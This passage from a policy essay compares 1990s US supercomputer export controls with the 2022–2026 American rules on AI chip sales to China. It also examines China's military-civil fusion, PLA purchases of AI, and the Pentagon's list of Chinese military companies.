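China refused inspections on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry, which had initially vouched for the Changsha buyer, reached an arrangement with Commerce. The arrangement did not cover the 105 machines exported between the passage of the law and June 1998. It also excluded 82 later machines because they lacked a Chinese certificate naming the end user, which American rules did not yet require. The arrangement gave inspectors little authority. GAO's Harold Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told senators that China regarded inspection requests as non-binding and wanted its own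 ministries to do the checking. American embassy staff could attend only by invitation, and China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived.

Even a successful visit mostly confirmed the computer's location. Officials at the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that it is easy to hide what a computer is doing, and that the inspectors had no computer training. Experts could have determined a machine's use by examining its internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive. Vaynman and Volpe's disclosure problem therefore arises even with a single machine.

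### Why the limits kept rising

The government raised the tier 3 limits three times in 14 months.

| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The civilian limit was 3.5 times the military one at the start and 1.6 times by February 2000. That August, the government replaced both with a single limit.

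Ordinary chips had overtaken the old limits. A separate GAO report from November 1999, *Export Controls*, listed a single AMD processor at 2,130 MTOPS and a Motorola one at 2,469, each above the original limit for a military buyer's whole computer. A machine with eight Intel processors reached 8,983, above the limit for civilians. The limits announced in July 1999 were close to the 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected from computers with four and eight processors a year later. Officials were basing the limits on the next generation of products, not on what a foreign army might do with them.

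The military uses were still as important as before. Johnson pointed out that American engineers designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By 2000 the Russian and Chinese armed forces could buy such machines without a licence. In his July 1999 report to Congress, Bill Clinton conceded that computers at any level of performance could do significant military work. He justified the new limits by saying that computers below them were too widely available to control. GAO could not assess that claim, because neither the law nor the report defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Commerce later defined "uncontrollable" by the volume of sales, the kind of processor and how easily a foreign customer could assemble and maintain the machine, but it gave no numbers.

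The limit on each machine also didn't cover several machines linked together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit. An Indian research centre had built one. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Los Alamos staff added that running a cluster was harder than building one, since people had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have done. Denying a country the finished supercomputer could therefore still slow its scientists down.

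### The case for selling

The Commerce Department called the old controls "a relic of the Cold War" and argued that computers were not a bottleneck for making weapons. American companies exported 301 high performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 3,330 in 1997. The later figure covers a slightly higher performance range, and GAO cautioned that the change in controls might not explain all of the growth. Allies bought most of the computers. China received 77 between January 1996 and September 1997, about 2 per cent of the total, but the US government cleared 1,924 for export to China over roughly the next 21 months.

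The administration also made a military argument for commercial sales. American forces depended on computers and processors from private companies, and those companies needed foreign customers to stay ahead. On this reasoning, a civilian sale to China helped pay for the next generation of American weapons. The law required the administration to assess what foreign armies could do with the computers, but its 1999 report to Congress made this argument instead. The Department of Energy had examined part of that question in 1998 and concluded that high performance computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other country's, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests.

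The most disputed part of the case was foreign availability, or whether buyers could get the same computers elsewhere. In *High Performance Computers*, Commerce reported that 31 of the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, wanted to lift controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS in 1998. It also listed manufacturers in Germany, France, Britain, Switzerland and India, most of whose machines rated below 5,000 MTOPS.

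GAO visited several of these countries and found few real competitors. Two of the three large Japanese manufacturers said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and a German company had made several sales there. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to America's. According to GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls*, US manufacturers reported losing no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals. China's own supercomputers used American technology. So in 1996 no third country was likely to undercut an American refusal to sell the faster machines, whereas one does in the earlier worked example.

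Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated test because the number of computers in circulation worldwide mattered, wherever they came from. The clusters showed that it was right about the direction of the market, but many of the parts in circulation were American, and Washington was itself allowing their export. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a 2026 CSIS column, William Reinsch, who ran the department's export controls in those years, still lists high performance computers among the products for which strict rules encouraged buyers to find alternatives. GAO's evidence from the 1990s does not show this happening in China, though it covers only a few years.

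### What carries over to AI chips

A performance limit on AI chips, like those the United States has used since 2022, can become outdated in the same way. Clustering also weakens it from the start, because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. A limit on each chip therefore makes a given amount of computing more expensive but doesn't cap the total. Officials who raise such a limit face the question GAO asked in 1998, which is what the rival's armed forces could do with hardware just below the new limit.

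Inspections have become harder to rely on. In the 1990s inspectors already had instructions to ask whether anyone could use a computer remotely. If a Chinese company rents chips in another country, an inspector would still find every chip where the exporter said it would be. Chips that report their location would help against smuggling but not against remote use. The number of chips is also a problem, because Commerce could not visit 390 computers in a year and one large data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips.

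Limits on AI chips may not become obsolete as quickly as the 1990s computer limits did. Many of the computers controlled then used the same kind of processors as desktop machines, so each new desktop chip made the limits more outdated. Advanced AI chips come from a few designers and factories, and consumers do not buy their equivalent for the home. Progress by Chinese chipmakers is more likely to make the AI chip limits obsolete, and it would make foreign availability a stronger argument against them than it was in 1996.

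Today's buyers are different too. Chelyabinsk-70 was a weapons laboratory with no civilian products, and a careful exporter could have found that out. The agencies disagreed more about Chinese telecommunications companies and universities, which had real civilian work and possible military ties. A Chinese AI developer with millions of chatbot users resembles them much more than it resembles Chelyabinsk-70.

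## US controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to distinguish between civilian and military buyers of the most powerful AI chips in China. Exporting any chip above a set level of performance to anywhere in China would require a licence. For most Chinese buyers, officials would apply a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave a strong reason to grant it.

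### Why Washington stopped asking who the buyer was

Until then the United States had restricted sales mainly according to who the buyer was, as it had in the 1990s, when it set separate civilian and military limits for computers. Since 2020, exporters had needed a licence to sell many ordinary electronic goods to the Chinese armed forces or to companies that supported them. The Commerce Department also kept a list of organisations that could not receive American goods without permission. In April 2021 it added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations that it said had helped build machines for the armed forces. Other Chinese buyers could still order Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

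These rules depended on exporters knowing who would end up with the chips. In June 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that nearly all of the 97 AI chips they had identified in Chinese military purchase records were American designs. The armed forces often bought through intermediaries, and a distributor with no obvious military ties would pass an American company's checks.

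AI also raised a problem that the sales to Russian weapons laboratories had not. Those laboratories needed the computers themselves to run simulations, but an army can use a language model that a private company has already trained, so the chips used to train it need never enter a military building. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reviews tenders in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sought to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. The developers had trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. Better screening of chip buyers would not have prevented this, because DeepSeek is a real company that wanted the chips for its own work.

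In October 2022 the Commerce Department justified its new export rule mainly on military grounds. It argued that advanced computing helped China design weapons, including nuclear ones, and speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. It also cited human rights abuses. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the aim as restricting technologies that China needed "to modernize its military capabilities". Although both justifications are mainly military, the rule covers the whole country.

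The old rules tried to reduce sB from the earlier worked example, the share of China's commercial gain that turns into military strength. The October 2022 rule reduced gB, the commercial gain itself, for every Chinese company that needed advanced chips. This makes sense if nobody can reduce the military share separately, but it does more harm because American sellers and Chinese civilians lose the trade too. Sullivan could still call the controls narrow because few products exceeded the limit.

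### Measuring a chip

To train or run a neural network, a chip mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each result to a running total, trillions of times. The US rules are based on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much of this work a chip can do.

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

The TPP formula multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 2 because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. It also multiplies by bit length so that officials can compare a speed at 8 bits with a speed at 16, since a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or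 about 15,800.

The figures below are rounded and come from the same calculation, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until the 2023 revision |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
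| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Like the MTOPS rating of the 1990s, TPP measures theoretical peak performance. It leaves out how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and how fast it reads from its own memory, and both matter a great deal for AI. Nvidia made use of each omission in turn in its products for China.

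The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia designed the H800 with a connection speed of 400 GB/s and almost the same processing performance as the H100. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024.

BIS closed this gap in November 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that companies could not get round the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. The revision kept the licensing requirement for all of China and added more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just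 below a threshold of 2,400. But it could read from memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the far more powerful H100. A model generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggested.

### The diffusion rule and the H20

Chinese companies could also get chips through other countries. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world. It placed few limits on close allies but capped most other countries, many of them at 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 chips like the H100. CNAS (2025) called the step unprecedented and thought it showed that Washington was able and willing to control access to computing power abroad.

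Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months. In the meantime exporters were unsure which of the older requirements still applied. One of these, from November 2023, required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that by then Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS did not order legitimate data centre operators to stop using the chips they already had.

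The US government changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the chip to China required a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the government agreed to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20's security.

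The payment is difficult to explain as a security measure. If the H20 helped the Chinese armed forces in April, it would help them just as much in August, and collecting 15 per cent of the price would not change that. The arrangement makes more sense if officials had decided that the military risk was small, or that American companies would lose more from leaving the Chinese market than the United States would gain in security.

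### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Its TPP was almost seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, put this into law by replacing the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. To qualify, the exporter has to certify several things:

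- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and reads from memory at less than 6,500 GB/s.
- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and the exports will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- The amount sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
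- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment, or a sample that it chooses, in the United States.
- The chips are not for military users or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and the Chinese recipient will screen its customers to keep such users from renting them.

The performance limits fit particular products. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example along with the H200, scores about 20,900 and reads from memory at about 6,000 GB/s, just inside both limits. Officials had also fitted the 1999 computer limits to upcoming products, but they could argue that those computers were becoming too common to control, whereas no Chinese company could make a chip like the H200 in large numbers.

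The 50 per cent cap limits China's gains relative to those of the United States, so the number of chips allowed rises with American demand. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, which would be a large addition to the country's computing power. The Chinese armed forces could do the same things with a model trained on those chips whether American companies had one million H200s or ten million. BIS wrote that it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, which is a different aim from denying the Chinese armed forces a technology.

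BIS dealt with the military risk through the conditions on users. The exporter must list any customers who will rent the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and any whose parent companies have headquarters there. If the Chinese buyer is itself a cloud company, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which rents out computing power, from training a model on H200s and publishing the weights. American officials would have trouble detecting a breach. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP in an afternoon, but BIS depends on the Chinese buyer's own screening to know who is using the chip a year later.

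BIS also treated Chinese companies more favourably inside China than outside it. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial. This distinction is hard to justify as a way of preventing military use, because an American embassy could probably inspect a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in China. It does help Washington count shipments and collect its charge.

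The charge is 25 per cent of the chips' value. Trump announced it with the sales in December, but BIS did not include it among the licence conditions. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but these chips are made in Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, so the government can tax them as imports.

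### Rented chips

US companies needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China, but a customer in Beijing could rent access to the same chips in a data centre in Johor. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

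The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the latest restriction on Chinese AI companies, narrowed this gap. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, told CNBC the following day that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. With H200s, the threshold works out as follows:

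12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, with about 32 million TPP, would have exceeded this threshold. But DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run used about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would take 760 chips about five months, ignoring differences between the H800 and the H200. A company willing to wait could therefore train a model like V3 without crossing the threshold, although the 2.8 million hours exclude earlier experiments, and newer models need much more computing.

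The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources and balance their work as one system. Training a large model usually requires chips that constantly exchange data, so dividing the work among unconnected sites would be difficult. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can serve different customers. The rule therefore hinders training more than it hinders selling AI services, which fits its stated purpose. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage about preventing these countries' companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI is the administration's name for AI.

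BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos, products or advertisements each user sees. Companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's creator, depend on them. This is one of the few places where the chip rules distinguish civilian work from other work by what the chips are used for. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exception can only be as reliable as the data centre's knowledge of what its customer is running.

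The rule is harder to avoid because it also covers data centres that start out with other customers and later serve Chinese ones, and American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small a part of the server's value they are. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also made claims about whether some past rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster called "contestable". Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that chips sent there were especially likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion.

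The same rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including a control on the weights of advanced models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the change. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is consistent with the January rule because the H200 is no longer one of the most advanced chips. But 500,000 H200s sold to China would provide as much computing as about 660 data centres at the November threshold.

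### What happened to Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies have been short of computing power. Zhipu AI, which released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025, limited new customers for its coding service to 20 per cent of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service often slows down. *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, published by the Asia Society, cites both cases as evidence that the controls work, and adds that Chinese AI executives call computing power the one thing holding them back in world markets. This evidence is limited on its own, because American companies also run short of chips after a popular release.

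The figures on manufacturing are more persuasive. According to the same commentary, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent in Taiwan, and only about a third as many of its chips work. If the first figure is the cost of processing each silicon wafer, a working chip from SMIC costs more than four times as much. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment contribute to this gap. China also can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, which limits the number of finished chips even when SMIC can make the processors.

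Huawei has made progress despite these problems. Its leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of the H200's. Huawei also sold a system that joined 384 of these chips, using more chips and much more electricity to make up for each chip's lower performance. The same approach made the 1990s computer limits less effective. But it requires many chips, and Huawei's main difficulty has been making enough.

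China's share of the world's computing power seems small for an economy of its size. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that 75 per cent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. It also counted machines by location, so computing that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia would not appear in China's share. The gap does not measure the effect of the controls either, because American companies were also spending much more on data centres.

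Smuggling reduced the effect of the controls by an uncertain amount. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A US indictment in 2026 concerned $2.5 billion of business involving the server maker Supermicro. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 60,000 chips. Smuggled chips usually cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so the controls still hinder buyers to some extent.

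The weak demand for the H200 is harder to explain, because Chinese companies desperate for computing power should have ordered many of them. Bessent attributed the low orders to Beijing's wish to build up its own chip industry, and a government that discourages purchases could cause both the shortage and the lack of orders. The 25 per cent charge and the conditions on remote customers also made the chips less attractive, and until November companies could rent better chips abroad. If renting was the main reason, H200 orders should rise once the 90 days are over. If they don't, Bessent's explanation becomes more likely, which would mean that Beijing chose to accept part of China's shortage.

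Chinese developers have still produced very good models. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled leading American systems in early 2025 with a fraction of the computing power, and Chinese models account for nearly 30 per cent of the world's use of open-source AI, according to the Asia Society commentary. The commentary responds that building a model is different from serving it to the world, which takes large numbers of ordinary chips. This is a good argument for the controls as a commercial weapon, but a weaker one for their military purpose.

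### What happened to the Chinese armed forces

The PLA wants AI and the chips to run it. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a CSET study of thousands of PLA procurement documents. They show the PLA trying to use AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and to make weapons more autonomous. It also seeks advanced chips, often American-designed ones.

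These documents support the official reason for the controls because they show American chips contributing to Chinese military projects, both directly and through commercial models. They do not show how much the controls have reduced that contribution. A tender lists what a military unit hoped to buy, which may differ from what it received, and does not show whether the system worked.

An army also needs fewer chips to run a model than a company with millions of customers does. Zhipu has to serve everyone who signs up, but a headquarters with a few thousand staff could run the same published model on a few machines. When chips are scarce, the armed forces could take what they need first. On this reasoning, a general shortage affects video apps and shopping sites before it affects the PLA. Duncan Hunter objected in the 1990s that an army could take over a civilian agency's computer. His objection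 applies even more strongly to published models, because the army needs only to copy them.

This reasoning fails for some military uses. An army would need many more chips to search for software flaws with thousands of copies of a model at once, or to train its own advanced models on secret data. If such uses become important, a country's total computing power will matter for its military strength, and a countrywide limit will make more sense than it did when armies mostly wanted to translate documents or identify objects in photographs.

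Many weapons need very little computing. A drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it carries its own small processor. A processor that does 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, has a TPP of only 800, about a third of the H20's. Lowering the limits to catch such a chip would mean restricting processors for cars, cameras and factory robots. A RAND report of February 2026 recommended that regulators focus less on widely available hardware and more on specialised military training data, according to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026).

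### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters of the controls can answer that better chips still lead to better models, and that the PLA uses whatever models Chinese companies produce. If a shortage of computing delays the next DeepSeek model by six months, the PLA also gets it six months later, even if it already has all the chips it needs to run the model. The size of this effect depends on how much the delay matters in a conflict, which is the weight w in the worked example. Nobody has a good estimate of w.

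The Asia Society commentary argues mainly that the restrictions should last long enough for American chips and software to become established around the world before Chinese companies can compete. That aim is commercial, whereas Sullivan promised in 2023 that the controls would concern only technology that could affect the military balance. Chinese officials who suspected otherwise can now cite an American argument for using the controls to win markets.

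Critics emphasize the harm the controls do. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, and lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. Critics also blame the controls for Chinese restrictions on rare earths and for pushing China to build its own chips. The last claim goes too far, since China has spent heavily on self-sufficiency since 2014, well before the chip rules. But the controls did give companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and those customers may not come back.

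Charles Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that export controls can delay China but cannot give the United States a lasting lead, so Washington should combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in its own industry. A delay is most useful when there is a plan for using the time. American companies could use it to win customers abroad. It is less clear what the American armed forces would do with an extra year, and delaying a Chinese model by a year does little for them if Chinese drones don't need that model.

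The argument for RAND's proposal is that military training data, unlike chips, has few civilian buyers, so controlling it would target the military share of China's gain, sB, with very little effect on ordinary trade. But China can collect much of this data itself, from its own exercises and weapons tests. American officials would also have to recognise the data after a developer had mixed it into a model's training set, and a finished model provides little evidence of which data went into it.

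## Military-civil fusion and the American lists of Chinese military companies

The chip rules of October 2022 treat all Chinese buyers alike because officials could not reliably tell which ones would help the Chinese military. For other purposes, Washington still judges Chinese companies one at a time. The Pentagon publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", to which it added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, to which it added the supercomputing organisations in 2021. Both lists depend on officials knowing how close a company is to the military, and China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to bring the two closer together.

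### What fusion is and who runs it

Chinese leaders have tried since the 1980s to make civilian industry and the arms industry support each other. Hu Jintao used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to direct the work. The government's national AI plan, published the same year, called for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

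American forces also rely on private companies. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, Stone and Wood compare fusion with civil-military integration, the American term for cooperation between government and commercial facilities in research, manufacturing and maintenance. They consider fusion much deeper because the state leads it and can use both government and commercial power to carry it out.

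Most of the government bodies involved also have ordinary civilian duties. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) coordinates weapons research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises companies that the central government owns, including arms makers and China Mobile. A company's tie to SASTIND may well mean weapons work, but a tie to MIIT or SASAC may mean only that the company is large and Chinese.

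### How civilian AI reaches the army

The simplest way for the PLA to get civilian AI is to buy it. PLA units publish requests for proposals, and companies bid much as they would for a city government's contract. Companies also work directly with the arms industry. In 2018, Baidu and an institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, set up a joint laboratory for command-and-control technology.

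Universities are another route for military-civil fusion. In 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published a tracker covering nearly 100 civilian universities and about 50 PLA institutions. The institute found that at least 68 universities were officially part of the defence system or supervised by SASTIND. Seven of these, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, grew out of the arms industry and still send it many of their graduates. But SASTIND helps supervise Peking University and other broad institutions where most people have nothing to do with weapons, so the 68 differ widely in how involved they are with the military.

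The state also gives companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt civilian products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. However, much of its support for industry has no stated military purpose. The drone maker DJI, for example, was one of 1,636 companies that China's main planning agency had recognised as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" by the end of 2020. That status can bring tax benefits and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan (roughly $0.7 million to $2.1 million).

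China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources. People who distrust Chinese companies often cite the intelligence law, but it concerns intelligence and does not require a software company to build targeting systems. The mobilisation law mainly covers war and emergencies. These laws affect what a company could refuse in a crisis more than what it sells now.

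### What the contract records show

The best measurements of military-civil fusion come from the PLA's purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown's CSET, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts had 1,560 winners, and the study sorts the 338 that won at least two into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are mostly young companies that also sell to civilian customers.

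Private companies make up most of the PLA's regular AI suppliers, but state-owned firms and institutes still get most of its spending. Of the fifteen organisations with the most awards, eleven were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. State conglomerates such as CETC and the arms maker Norinco also received most of the money, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 regular suppliers were nontraditional vendors, which tended to supply software, data services and parts of larger systems.

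These proportions are uncertain because the researchers did not sort the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract each. If every notice had one winner, those organisations took about 43 per cent of the contracts. Public notices also leave out secret work, which goes to companies with security clearances, so the state firms' real share is probably larger.

An earlier CSET study of PLA contracts from 2020 identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private companies founded after 2010. Only 8 per cent, or about 22 companies, appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. A small supplier can win a contract and deliver the product before American officials have heard of it.

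In the same two years, the PLA requested proposals not only for command, surveillance and targeting but also for tools to follow foreign news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict social unrest, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul. Many requests set short deadlines, which suits small software companies that can adapt an existing product. Short deadlines also let the PLA try many things cheaply and drop those that fail.

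### Models that nobody has to sell

Contract records do not cover software that the army downloads. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They adjusted the model using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban against a foreign army.

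Chinese models have since taken Llama's place in much of this work. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The comparison does not show whether the assessments were any good.

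Contract records would list Norinco, a state arms maker, as the seller, although the model came from a private company. So the records understate how much the army relies on commercial AI. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot stop the army from using them, and Meta's decision to publish had nothing to do with military-civil fusion.

### Two readings of fusion

American officials have often described fusion as a working system that makes every Chinese company a potential military supplier. In 2020 the State Department argued that the Party was reorganising Chinese science so that each innovation would advance both the economy and the army. If that is right, sB, the military share of China's gain, is high for every company, and a government gains little by examining companies individually.

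Others regard fusion as an ambition that China has only partly achieved. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued this in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), pointing to secrecy rules, procurement barriers and the reluctance of private companies. For years, a company that wanted to make weapons had needed up to four certificates, covering matters such as quality control and the protection of secrets. State arms makers already had these, along with long relationships with the officers who chose suppliers. Private companies also had to consider their foreign customers.

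Kania and Laskai called concerns about military-civil fusion legitimate in a Defense One article about their findings (2021), noting that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army. But they objected to exaggeration. The first Trump administration had justified its attempt to ban TikTok partly by calling the app an active participant in fusion, but produced little evidence of harm to national security. Kania later told a congressional commission, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), that the policy was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy for overtaking the United States, especially in new fields such as AI and robotics.

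The contract records contain evidence for both sides. State firms and institutes still held eleven of the top fifteen places almost a decade after Xi made fusion a national strategy, which would be hard to explain if every private company were already a military supplier. But hundreds of private companies were winning repeat contracts. A company's reluctance to do military work also does not necessarily keep the army from using its products. The robot maker Unitree signed a pledge in 2022 not to arm its robots. Two years later, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. Anyone can buy such a robot in a shop, so the army did not need the company's consent.

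### The Pentagon's list

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies in 1998. The original definition covered companies that the PLA owned or controlled and others that American military intelligence had named. Congress expanded it in 2004 to cover companies linked to government ministries and the defence industry. The current list is based on section 1260H of a defence law for the 2021 fiscal year, and Congress widened the definition again in December 2024. Congress kept widening the definition over a period when officials were loosening their limits on computers as the technology spread.

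A company that does commercial business and operates directly or indirectly in the United States can now qualify as a Chinese military company in two ways. It can be owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the PLA, the security services, SASAC, MIIT or SASTIND, or it can be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. The 2024 amendment defined "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", which gives officials wide discretion.

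The Pentagon's June 2026 list named 188 companies, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list* (Stan, 2026). WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) reports 17 new parent companies, 48 new subsidiaries of companies already listed, and ten removals. Since the 2024 amendment, the Pentagon has had to publish a reason for each listing. The table shows the reasons that the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives for some AI and robotics companies, and the year Commerce put each on its own list.

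| Company | Main ties the Pentagon gave in June 2026 | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | SASAC, MIIT | No |
| Baidu | SASAC, MIIT | No |
| Tencent | PLA | No |
| SenseTime | SASAC, MIIT | 2019 |
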